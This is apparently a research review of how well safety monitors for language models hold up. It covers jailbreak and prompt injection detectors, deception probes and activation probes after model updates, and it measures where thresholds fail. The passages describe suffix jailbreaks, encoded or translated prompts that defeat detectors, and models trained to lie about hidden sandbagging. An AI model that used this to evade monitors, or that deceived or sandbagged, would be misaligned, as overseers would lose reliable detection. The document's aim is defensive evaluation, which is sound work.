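MTK on Llama-2, the detector in the earlier example, caught 11.4% of one family of jailbreaks, which add a specially built string of text to the request. It caught all of them when the threshold was slightly lower.

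The test used 500 benign prompts and 500 attacks. Lowering the threshold raises the number of flagged benign prompts from 27 to 38 and the number of caught attacks from 57 to 500. Every attack outscores at least 92.4% of the benign prompts, so the AUROC is at least 0.924. But 27 benign prompts outscore 443 of the attacks, and a 5% limit allows only 25 false alarms, so the monitor can catch at most 57 attacks within that limit.

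If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, MTK's AUROC of 0.942 against this family would give a detection rate of about 73% at the first threshold and 79% at the second. The rate actually jumps from 11.4% to 100% because this family's scores are crowded together, which makes detection very sensitive to small errors in the threshold. This threshold was set on about 1,000 benign prompts, so its true false-positive rate varies by about 1.4 percentage points either way through sampling alone.

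On Llama-3, by contrast, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 against the same family but caught 0.2% of it at a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Tehabsim and colleagues regard this miss as stable, whereas the Llama-2 result could change with a different sample of benign prompts.

The original attack prompts all shared one underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new prompts from different requests and scored each with and without the added string. This is the paper's most tightly controlled change of input.

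| Model | AUROC without string | AUROC with string | Detection without string | Detection with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.979 | 0.940 | 93.5% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3 | 0.986 | 0.851 | 96.9% | 0.7% |
| Mistral | 0.978 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Vicuna | 0.781 | 0.745 | 6.7% | 1.8% |

On Llama-2, the string lowered the AUROC by only 0.039 but cut detection by 82 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would have seen a slightly weaker monitor.

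### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a ranking failure, the monitor does not reliably score attacks higher than benign prompts, so the AUROC is low and no threshold works well. In an operating-point failure, the AUROC is high, but the monitor catches few attacks at the false-positive rate the deployer can tolerate.

An operating-point failure can have two causes, which need different remedies. The threshold may be in the wrong place, so a better one would catch more attacks within the same limit on false alarms. Or the highest-scoring benign prompts may score above the attacks, so every threshold within the limit misses them.

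| Cause of the failure | Example | Does moving the threshold help? |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor ranks attacks poorly | HiddenDetect on Llama-3, with an AUROC of 0.090 against the attacks with an added string | No |
| Attacks overlap with the highest-scoring benign prompts | MTK on Llama-3, with an AUROC of 0.918 against the same attacks and 0.2% detection | Only by exceeding the limit on false alarms |
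| The threshold is in the wrong place | MTK with a threshold set on Dolly, flagging 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts instead of 5% | Yes |

Detectors of AI-generated images give an example of a misplaced threshold. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing these detectors, evaluates each one at its default threshold of 0.5. On the hardest images, one detector had an AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the generated images, because it scored almost all images, real and generated, below 0.5. It flagged fewer than 0.05% of real images. Most users would accept a much higher false-positive rate, so they could lower the threshold to catch more generated images. Another detector flagged 59% of real images at the same threshold.

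Overlap among the highest-scoring prompts matters more when the limit on false alarms is stricter. The following results for MTK are averages over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

| Model | AUROC | Detection at 5% target | Detection at 1% target | Actual FPR at 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
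| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% | 2.0% |

Vicuna has the lowest AUROC but the highest detection rate at the 1% target. Part of its advantage comes from a looser threshold, since it flagged ten of the 500 benign prompts while Llama-3 and Mistral flagged three. Among detectors that read model internals, the linear probe on Llama-3 had the best average at the 1% target, 41.6%. On Mistral, MTK caught every attack with an added string at the 5% target but only 0.2% of them at the 1% target.

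Contrary to the usual pattern, the perplexity baseline had an average AUROC of only 0.574 on Llama-2 but caught 17.1% of attacks at the 1% target, more than MTK did. It caught every attack with an added string, because those strings look like gibberish, but few of the others. A monitor that recognises one kind of attack very well can therefore be more useful at a strict threshold than one that ranks every kind fairly well.

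### Measuring ranking, calibration and threshold transfer separately

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how changing the prompts affects one monitor's ranking, probability calibration and threshold. The monitor inserts a short learned sequence into the instructions before a user's prompt and measures how strongly Llama-3.1-8B attends to it. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts converts these measurements into a score from 0 to 1.

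The researchers then froze the classifier, with its threshold at 0.5, and tested it on WildJailbreak (a collection of adversarial prompts and harmless lookalikes), paraphrases and translations. They applied each transformation to safe and harmful prompts alike, so the transformation didn't indicate whether a prompt was harmful. The last column shows the F1 score after they moved the threshold using a labelled fifth of the new data. Changes are relative to the first row.

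| Prompts | AUROC | Change in AUROC | ECE | F1, frozen threshold | Change in F1 | F1, moved threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 0.985 | – | 0.045 | 0.925 | – | 0.937 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | −0.135 | 0.366 | 0.559 | −0.366 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | −0.127 | 0.203 | 0.734 | −0.191 | 0.769 |
| English round trip | 0.987 | +0.002 | 0.041 | 0.950 | +0.025 | 0.950 |
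| Chinese | 0.802 | −0.183 | 0.247 | 0.731 | −0.194 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | −0.207 | 0.232 | 0.688 | −0.237 | 0.749 |

Whenever performance fell, F1 at the frozen threshold fell by more than AUROC, and Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to, because F1 and AUROC are different quantities, and a loss of 0.366 in F1 is not directly comparable with a loss of 0.135 in AUROC. Moving the threshold also recovered only 0.105 of the 0.366 lost on WildJailbreak, smaller shares of the losses on paraphrases and French, and nothing on Chinese.

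F1 also depends on how common harmful prompts are, so Luo and colleagues reweighted every dataset to make safe and harmful prompts count equally. A threshold chosen on the original source then gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, and the best possible threshold gave 0.796. Most of the apparent threshold failure for this monitor therefore came from the change in the proportion of harmful prompts. This was not true of every score they tested. The largest remaining gap was for a score with an AUROC of 0.784, which had an F1 of 0.420 at the threshold chosen on the original source and 0.725 at the best one.

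A test at a stricter threshold gives better evidence about deployment. Luo and colleagues used 500 safe prompts to set a threshold that would allow 1% false positives. It flagged 1.2% of new safe prompts from the same source. On WildJailbreak, it flagged only 0.2% of safe prompts and caught 3% of harmful ones, while a threshold set correctly for that data caught 25%. The misplaced threshold therefore lowered detection by 22 percentage points. Even the correct threshold missed the other 75% of harmful prompts, because their scores overlapped with those of safe prompts.

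In this case the threshold drifted in the opposite direction from the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on Dolly. It became too strict and missed attacks, which an operator is less likely to notice because users complain about false alarms but don't report missed attacks. On another set of prompts, a 1% threshold from the original source was higher than every score, safe or harmful, so it blocked nothing.

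Some changes destroyed the ranking itself. When Luo and colleagues rewrote both safe and harmful prompts in three simple text encodings, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is about chance. The same happened with four other language models. Encoding only the harmful prompts gave an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, but that score mostly measures whether the monitor can recognise encoded text. Machine translation into Japanese reversed the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.228. Luo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the translations, which were unusually similar to one another, and do not count it as clean evidence about the monitor.

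### Deception probes with thresholds fixed on control data

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained activation probes to tell honest replies from deceptive ones. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies in a control set of ordinary conversations.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% detection rate on the role-playing test only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate should be the 99th percentile of those averages across the control replies. The code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled from all the control replies. With the threshold computed on whole replies, detection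 fell to 73.2%. The correction changes only the threshold, so it cannot have changed the AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that small choices, such as which layer to read, could change recall a great deal.

Cooney and colleagues also compared two kinds of lying. In one, a prompt told the model to lie. In the other, the model denied a hidden behaviour it had learned in training, such as deliberately underperforming on maths questions. They trained every detector afresh for each model and set each threshold to flag 1% of control replies, so the comparison is more about the type of lie than the change of model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and 1 minus the false-positive rate, and 0.5 is chance.

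| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Weaker ranking could explain the drop to 0.52 even if the threshold was placed correctly. If honest and deceptive replies have normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 gives a balanced accuracy of at most 0.68, and only 0.54 at a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. The first probe's result is close to that second figure. The second probe had the same AUROC but a balanced accuracy of 0.65, so either its threshold fell at a more useful point among the scores or its scores had a different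 distribution. In both cases, the AUROC did not show how differently the two detectors performed at their thresholds.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Cooney and colleagues checked the trained models' reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said, but this evidence is only probabilistic. Some responses labelled as lies may therefore not be lies, and a detector cannot find a lie in those.

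### A wide gap on familiar prompts

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. A wide gap between a detector's scores on familiar data does not guarantee that it will work well on other data. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) trained three prompt injection detectors, chose each threshold on validation data and froze it. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on new prompts of the familiar kind but flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, taken from public collections.

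For the strongest type of detector, the threshold chosen on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs, probably because the scores were saturated. If nearly all benign prompts score close to 0 and nearly all attacks close to 1, almost any threshold between them gives the same F1, so the choice is close to arbitrary. Such a monitor would appear to have a very large margin on the validation data, but the harmless security prompts still scored on the attack side.

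Shire and Kim then tried every threshold from 0 to 1, but none gave any of the three detectors both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the difficult benign prompts. The scores of attacks and benign prompts overlapped too much for a better threshold to solve the problem. Training on extra harmless prompts that resembled attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained.

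These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so a third does not estimate the false-positive rate in ordinary use. Results also vary with the kind of difficulty. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) kept thresholds fixed on three new sets of prompts and found that the best detector changed from one set to another. A simple model based on word frequencies remained competitive on the set whose harmless prompts contained attack-like wording.

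### Separating margin from ranking

None of these experiments varies the margin while holding the AUROC fixed. Changing the prompts is a poor way to test compression, because new prompts alter the quantity a monitor computes internally, and any later rescaling of the score shrinks that change too. A useful experiment would compare two monitors with equal AUROCs but different separation relative to the spread of their scores, and apply their frozen thresholds to the same new prompts.

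Tehabsim and colleagues rebuilt MTK with 50 random seeds on each model. Its overall AUROC changed relatively little, but on Mistral its detection of attacks with an added string ranged from 0% to 100%. Redrawing only the stored prompts that MTK uses for comparison produced the same range. This is strong evidence that monitors with similar overall AUROCs can behave very differently at a threshold. It doesn't isolate the effect of margin, though, because the ranking of that one attack family could also change between draws without much effect on the average over twelve families.

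Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, instead matched two monitors by setting each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. One monitor was a guard model. The other added to the guard's score a measure of how far a conversation's internal states were from those of the training data. Both caught about 91% of familiar unsafe conversations. On safe conversations translated into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none, while the combined monitor flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used for the distance measure cut that to 7.6%.

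The two monitors had almost the same false-positive and detection rates on familiar data, so those rates did not reveal the difference. The guard's perfect result on Swahili does not show that it is robust, because the test included no unsafe Swahili conversations. A guard that gave everything in Swahili a low score would have done equally well. On seven unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in English and code, the guard's detection rate averaged only 38.8% and ranged from zero for insecure code to 82.7% for attempts to control the user. Without AUROCs for those tests, we cannot tell how much of the loss came from ranking and how much from the threshold.

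The closest measurement of relative margin is in *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026), which measures the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, in standard deviations, for probes on nine language models. Sim and Park trained each probe on six safety benchmarks and tested it on a seventh. An optimised linear boundary had a separation of 2.80 on the training benchmarks but only 0.85 on the three hardest held-out ones. The separation for a simpler score, based on a prompt's distances to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt, fell only from 1.05 to 0.96.

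The linear boundary had a much larger margin than the simpler score in training, but a smaller one on new prompts. This is evidence against using a monitor's margin on familiar data, even measured in standard deviations, to predict how it will handle unfamiliar data. On the hard benchmarks, the simpler score also caught more unsafe prompts at a 5% false-positive rate (37.5% against 33.8%) and had a higher AUROC (0.837 against 0.825). The two scores already differed in ranking accuracy on familiar prompts, where the linear boundary had the higher AUROC (0.950 against 0.883).

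Detection at a fixed false-positive rate also doesn't show how a frozen threshold would have performed. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, acknowledges this limit in its results at a 1% false-positive rate. It set each threshold using the benign test prompts, which favours the detectors because a deployer has to choose the threshold in advance.

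## Experiments that replace the model a probe reads

If a company updates a language model but keeps the probe and threshold it built for the old version, the same prompts produce different internal states and therefore different scores. In several experiments, the new scores ranked prompts about as well as the old ones, but the old threshold no longer gave the false-positive rate it was set for.

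### Why an update moves the scores

A linear probe reads the model's internal state at one layer, which is a list of several thousand numbers. It standardises each number using that number's mean and standard deviation in the probe's training data, multiplies it by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get a score. Updating the model changes the list that the same prompt produces. If the standardised list z changes by Δz, the score changes by w·Δz, where w is the list of weights.

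Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that movement perpendicular to the probe's weights, w, leaves the score unchanged. But the movement can be so large that even its small component along w matters. Shire and Kim showed this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B (training it further on new examples). After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the average benign prompt had moved 28.9 standardised units, but only about 0.04 of a unit along w. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it had moved 51.2 units. This movement was almost perpendicular to w, at an angle of about 88 degrees, but it still shifted the average benign prompt about 2.1 units toward the harmful side.

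Across the tested layers, the false-positive rate was typically off its target by a factor of 1.6 after the Alpaca training and by a factor of 10 after the safety training. Longer training did not make the error worse, but each result comes from a single training run.

If harmful and benign prompts move by about the same amount along the probe's weights, their scores shift almost uniformly, and a uniform shift does not change the AUROC.

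### Thresholds that fail in both directions

Shire and Kim tested 16 updates between publicly released models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 test cells. In each cell, they trained probes on the old model, chose the layer where the probes ranked prompts best, and set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the new model with the probe and threshold unchanged. Because few benign prompts determine a 1% threshold, they repeated the split between threshold-setting and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

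In this study, a monitor "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls by at least half. Ten cells failed closed, one failed open and seven stayed between those limits. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

The table shows eight of the cells. A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruct model is also trained to follow instructions. Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix are collections of safe and harmful prompts.

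| Update | Dataset | FPR after ÷ FPR before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.9170 | 0.9112 |
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% | 89.4% | 0.9704 | 0.9665 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.9199 | 0.9213 |
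| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.9163 | 0.9161 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.9093 | 0.9133 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.9814 | 0.9808 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.9776 | 0.9733 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training stage | WildGuardMix | 0.9 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 0.9868 | 0.9867 |

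In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives a ratio of 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 splits.) The detection rate doubled, but only because the threshold had become much looser. With a new threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate on the updated model was 35.1%, slightly lower than before the update.

The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect. The false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous value, and the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator is less likely to notice this drop in detection than a rise in false alarms.

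These rates give a rough idea of how far the scores moved. If the scores in each group were normally distributed and kept their spread, the worst fail-closed case would require benign scores to rise by 1.3 standard deviations and harmful scores by 1.1. The fail-open case would require both groups to fall by about one standard deviation. These shifts are large, since an AUROC of 0.917 corresponds to a separation of only about two standard deviations between the groups, but the AUROC hardly changed because the groups moved together.

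A 1% false-alarm target puts the threshold near the top of the benign scores, wherever the harmful scores are, so a wider gap between the two would not by itself have prevented the extra false alarms. A wide gap helps only if the deployer sets the threshold higher than the target requires, which leaves room for drift but loses some detections.

The two updates tested on both datasets weakly suggest that false positives rise less when the probe separates the classes better. The Mistral-7B probe separated the classes better on WildGuardMix than on Aegis 2.0, and its false positives rose by a factor of 9.5 on WildGuardMix and 17.4 on Aegis 2.0. The update from the base Llama-3-8B to its instruct version shows the same pattern, with factors of 2.1 and 2.4. But the ranges across splits overlap, and the two datasets contain different benign prompts, so better separation may not explain the smaller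 increases.

Safe prompts that sound dangerous were a particular problem. On the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, many of which contain alarming words, the share that the Mistral-7B probe flagged at one layer rose from 5.3% to 48.0%. The failure also occurred with a nonlinear probe. When Shire and Kim used a small neural network as the probe in the nine cells with base models, it failed closed in seven, compared with eight for the linear probe.

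At a 5% target, only five cells failed closed, one failed open and twelve stayed between the limits. This fits the rule that a given shift multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the target is stricter. Updates still did damage at the looser target, according to another test that counted an update as damaging only if the new error clearly exceeded the threshold's ordinary sampling error. By that test, six of the seven updates on Aegis 2.0 were damaging at a 5% target, compared with two at 1%, where sampling error is larger.

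### Explaining the change with a shift and a spread

Shire and Kim also tested whether two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, could account for the change in false positives. Call these μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Their two-moment model takes each old benign score x and replaces it with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀.

This shifts the old scores to the new mean and rescales them to the new spread, but keeps the shape of their distribution. The model's estimate of the new false-positive rate is the share of adjusted scores at or above the old threshold.

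For example, suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the mean to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold is (2.33 − 0.8)/1.2 = 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and it flags about 10% of benign prompts. If only the mean had changed, it would flag about 6%.

Shire and Kim developed the model on their first set of updates (Phase 1). They then recorded predictions about its accuracy in 63 cells from a second set (Phase 2), before they had test scores for those cells. The cells cover nine updates at several layers each. The table gives the share of cells in which the model's estimate of the change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. A cell "moved" if its false-positive rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5.

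| Cells | Shift and spread | Shift only |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, the 120 that moved | 85.8% | 26.7% |
| Phase 2, all 63 | 90.5% | 73.0% |
| Phase 2, the 22 that moved | 77.3% | 40.9% |

The 90.5% figure makes the model look better than it is, because most of the 63 cells barely changed. A prediction of no change would have been within a factor of 1.5 for 41 of them (65%). The other 22 cells, which changed more, are a harder test. The model was right in 17 of these, while the shift alone was right in 9. However, Shire and Kim chose those 22 cells after seeing the results and had not made a separate prediction for them.

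The model explains the change but does not forecast it, because it uses the new scores of the same benign prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates. It was also less accurate when Shire and Kim artificially moved all the scores up or down, with only 65.6% of its estimates within a factor of 1.5. Every miss came from a downward shift, which leaves very few benign prompts above the threshold to count.

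The model's success supports the objection to measuring margin in raw score units, because its estimate would stay the same if every score and the threshold shrank by the same factor. The thresholds failed after the updates because the scores moved far relative to their spread, and the experiment gives no evidence that a narrow score band caused the failure.

### Which updates do the damage

The failures were much more common in Phase 1, where eight of the nine main cells failed closed, than in Phase 2, where two failed closed and one failed open. Every Phase 1 update started from a base model, while all but one in Phase 2 started from a model that had already been through further training. Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference in failures to the kind of update, because the input format also differed between phases. In Phase 1, they gave both models the raw prompt, even though instruct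 models normally receive prompts in a chat format. In Phase 2, they used each instruct model's own chat format.

*The Base Case*, an anonymous paper submitted in October 2026, provides some evidence that the kind of update matters. Shire and Kim report that it applied the same probes, with a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, across the training stages of two models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. The rankings held up, but the false-positive rate at that threshold drifted. It drifted less when the update started from a model that had already had further training. Shire and Kim's own results for late training stages agree. In the last two steps of training for OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, the false-positive rate ended between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value.

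Some of the Phase 2 results depend on how the probe was built. Shire and Kim normally averaged the internal states over the words of the user's message. When they used only the last position of the prompt instead, no Phase 2 cell failed closed, and two more failed open. That test also reselected the layer, so the position may not be the only cause. In three Phase 2 updates, the input format changed along with the model, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

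The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Shire and Kim assume that a deployer would keep the same probe and threshold through an update, but they do not show that any company does so. Only one cell failed open, which is too few to estimate how common that failure is. Still, the study shows that an ordinary public update can ruin a threshold while barely changing the AUROC.

### Updates that also damage the ranking

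A probe's rankings do not always survive a change to the model it reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two instruct models after twelve kinds of update. These included quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

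Duan calls a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC a big drop. Only 1.9% of the 840 quantisation tests had one, compared with about 43% of the LoRA tests and 54% of the tests that fine-tuned an already quantised model. In each group of fine-tuning tests, 13.75% of probes ended with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

Duan also measured the change in detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The following medians cover all the updates, including the mostly harmless quantisation.

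| What the probe detects | Change in AUROC | Change in detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Requests a model should refuse | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

The probes for personal information lost the most AUROC, but the probes for harmful prompts and high-stakes situations lost more detection at the strict operating point. A deployer who used AUROC to decide which probe to check first would have chosen badly. These detection losses reflect worse ranking at the low-false-positive end of the ROC curve. Duan did not report how many benign prompts the old thresholds would have flagged, so we can't tell from the study how far those thresholds drifted.

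By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 main cells would count as damaged. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layer. Duan combined results from six layers, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer with the best ranking before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim found falls in AUROC of up to 0.106. Their LoRA experiments still produced a much smaller median fall than Duan's, about 0.009 compared with 0.037, and they could not explain why.

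Fine-tuning usually preserves the information that a probe needs. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had mostly changed the direction in which benign and harmful prompts differed, so the old probes' weights no longer matched it.

Tsatsos measured that change of direction. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruct model and a "distilled" model fine-tuned on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

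A 30-degree rotation can leave most of a probe's separation intact. If rotation were the only change and the two groups formed equal round clouds, the old probe would keep cos θ of the available separation, where θ is the angle, or 87% at 30 degrees. The probes on the distilled models kept between 88% and 98%, more than their angles predicted, which suggests that some of the rotation was perpendicular to the probes' weights.

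Tsatsos concludes that probes can be reused after these updates, but his results at a fixed threshold are less reassuring. At the probes' default threshold, an estimated 50% chance that a prompt is unsafe, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmful-sounding but benign prompts with the base models and 38% to 68% with the distilled ones. These figures do not estimate false alarms in ordinary use, because the threshold was not set for a target false-positive rate and the prompts are deliberately difficult. Still, the false-positive rate rose while the AUROC on the same test changed by only −0.015 to +0.042.

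Similarity between two models' internal states also poorly predicts whether a threshold set on one will work on the other. Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate tripled after an update from the base model Llama-3-8B to the base model Llama-3.1-8B, even though a standard similarity measure was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer they compared.

Similarity figures also need a baseline. Varshney found that quantising a small Qwen model to 4 bits rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by about 15 degrees. But within the quantised model, estimates of this direction from two separate halves of the prompts differed by about 11 degrees, so much of the 15-degree difference could be sampling error. Varshney still counts the change as real because it exceeds the usual difference between halves by more than twice the spread of that difference. Quantising to 8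 bits produced no detectable rotation.

Varshney used artificial data to demonstrate the distinction between shifted scores and a weakened signal, which helps explain the other results. Shire and Kim's main cells mostly look like shifts, sometimes with a change of spread, and a new threshold can correct these. Many of Duan's fine-tuned models also had a weaker signal along the old probe's weights, which a new threshold cannot restore. When Varshney applied both changes to the artificial scores at once, moving the threshold recovered only 43% of the accuracy that retraining the probe would have.

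### A simulated drift that destroys the ranking

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from a language model's internal states, then added random noise to those states to imitate a model update. Noise of size 0.02 reduced the AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a deployer who tracked confidence alone might not have noticed the failure.

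Sahoo and colleagues' formula for their main type of noise implies a rotation of about 31 to 33 degrees, although they describe it as about one degree. The smaller angle would mean that the classifier is extraordinarily fragile. They first scale each internal state, a list of 896 or 1,024 numbers, to a length of 1, then add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every number. For 896 numbers, the total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the original list, so the angle is about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. With 1,024 numbers, it is 33 degrees. Rotating a list of 896 numbers by one degree would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0006.

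The one-degree figure does fit another type of drift in the same paper, which adds the same vector, of length 0.02, to every internal state. But this drift shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, so it should hardly affect the AUROC. The paper reports that the AUROC fell to around chance under every type of drift at its largest size, which is hard to reconcile with the formula for this type.

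A probe can still rank prompts well after a rotation of 31 degrees. In a preliminary experiment, Tsatsos found that distillation rotated the internal states of individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees on average, depending on the model. The probes in his main experiment still ranked prompts about as well as before. The results probably differ because a real update moves similar prompts in similar ways, whereas Sahoo and colleagues' main noise moves each prompt independently. Independent movement reorders the scores, which lowers the AUROC. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that their simulated drift may not resemble that from real updates.

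## Records from content moderation systems in use

Websites and social networks set thresholds on automated harm scores years before companies needed monitors for chatbots. Their records show how changes to scores or thresholds affect real users. However, these platforms seldom publish score distributions, so outsiders may be able to count removed posts but can't tell how many others scored close to the threshold.

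### Perspective and the thresholds its users chose

Perspective API is a free online service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google unit, launched it in 2017 and defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Perspective gives each comment a score from 0 to 1, and the website chooses the threshold.

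The comment software Talk has a default threshold of 0.8 for Perspective's toxicity score, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. Talk warns a commenter whose text scores above the threshold and lets them rewrite it. If the new version also scores above the threshold, Talk holds it for a moderator. In the forum software Discourse, the suggested lower limit for Perspective's separate severe toxicity score is 0.7. Researchers have mostly used thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7.

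Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that 70% of such comments on a given site are toxic. If 0.7 is accurate for that dataset, the same evidence gives a comment only about an 11% chance of being toxic on a site where 5% of comments are toxic.

### The same tweets in German and English

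Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions for toxicity with Perspective. The German versions scored higher by a median of 0.085. That is 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, although the paper describes it as 8.5% more toxic. The relative difference was much larger, with a median score of 0.132 across all the German vaccine tweets in the study and 0.012 for the translations.

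Two checks suggest that machine translation, which might have softened the insults, was not the main cause of the higher German scores. Italian tweets scored almost the same as their English translations, and Italian tweets translated into German again scored higher than the same tweets translated into English. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English summaries of the same topics.

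At a threshold of 0.7, which Perspective's documentation recommended, a website would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English. This tenfold figure may depend on a small number of tweets, because few of the translations are likely to score above 0.7. The better-known fourfold figure comes from repeating the comparison at many thresholds, which gave a median increase of 430%, or strictly 5.3 times as many. Lee, in *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*, attributes the fourfold figure to the default threshold, where the paper's own figure is ten.

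A margin based on typical tweets would not have warned of the tenfold increase in flags. The median English translation scores 0.69 below the threshold of 0.7, about eight times the median difference of 0.085. But the number of flags depends on the highest-scoring tweets, whose scores must have shifted by much more than that. A uniform shift of 0.085 would have the same effect as lowering the English threshold to 0.615, which would produce ten times as many flags only if ten times as many translations scored above 0.615 as above 0.7. If the number of tweets fell that steeply across the whole scale, only about six in a billion would score above 0.7.

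Nogara and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and its difference from the English score, and conclude that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most English scores are close to zero. The difference therefore nearly equals the German score, and the two would correlate strongly whether or not the bias was worse for more toxic tweets. Grouping the tweets by their English scores would be a fairer test.

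The German scores also contained many ties. A few exact values accounted for more than 10% of the scores of tweets from German-speaking countries. The researchers could not find any words or characters that explained the repeated values.

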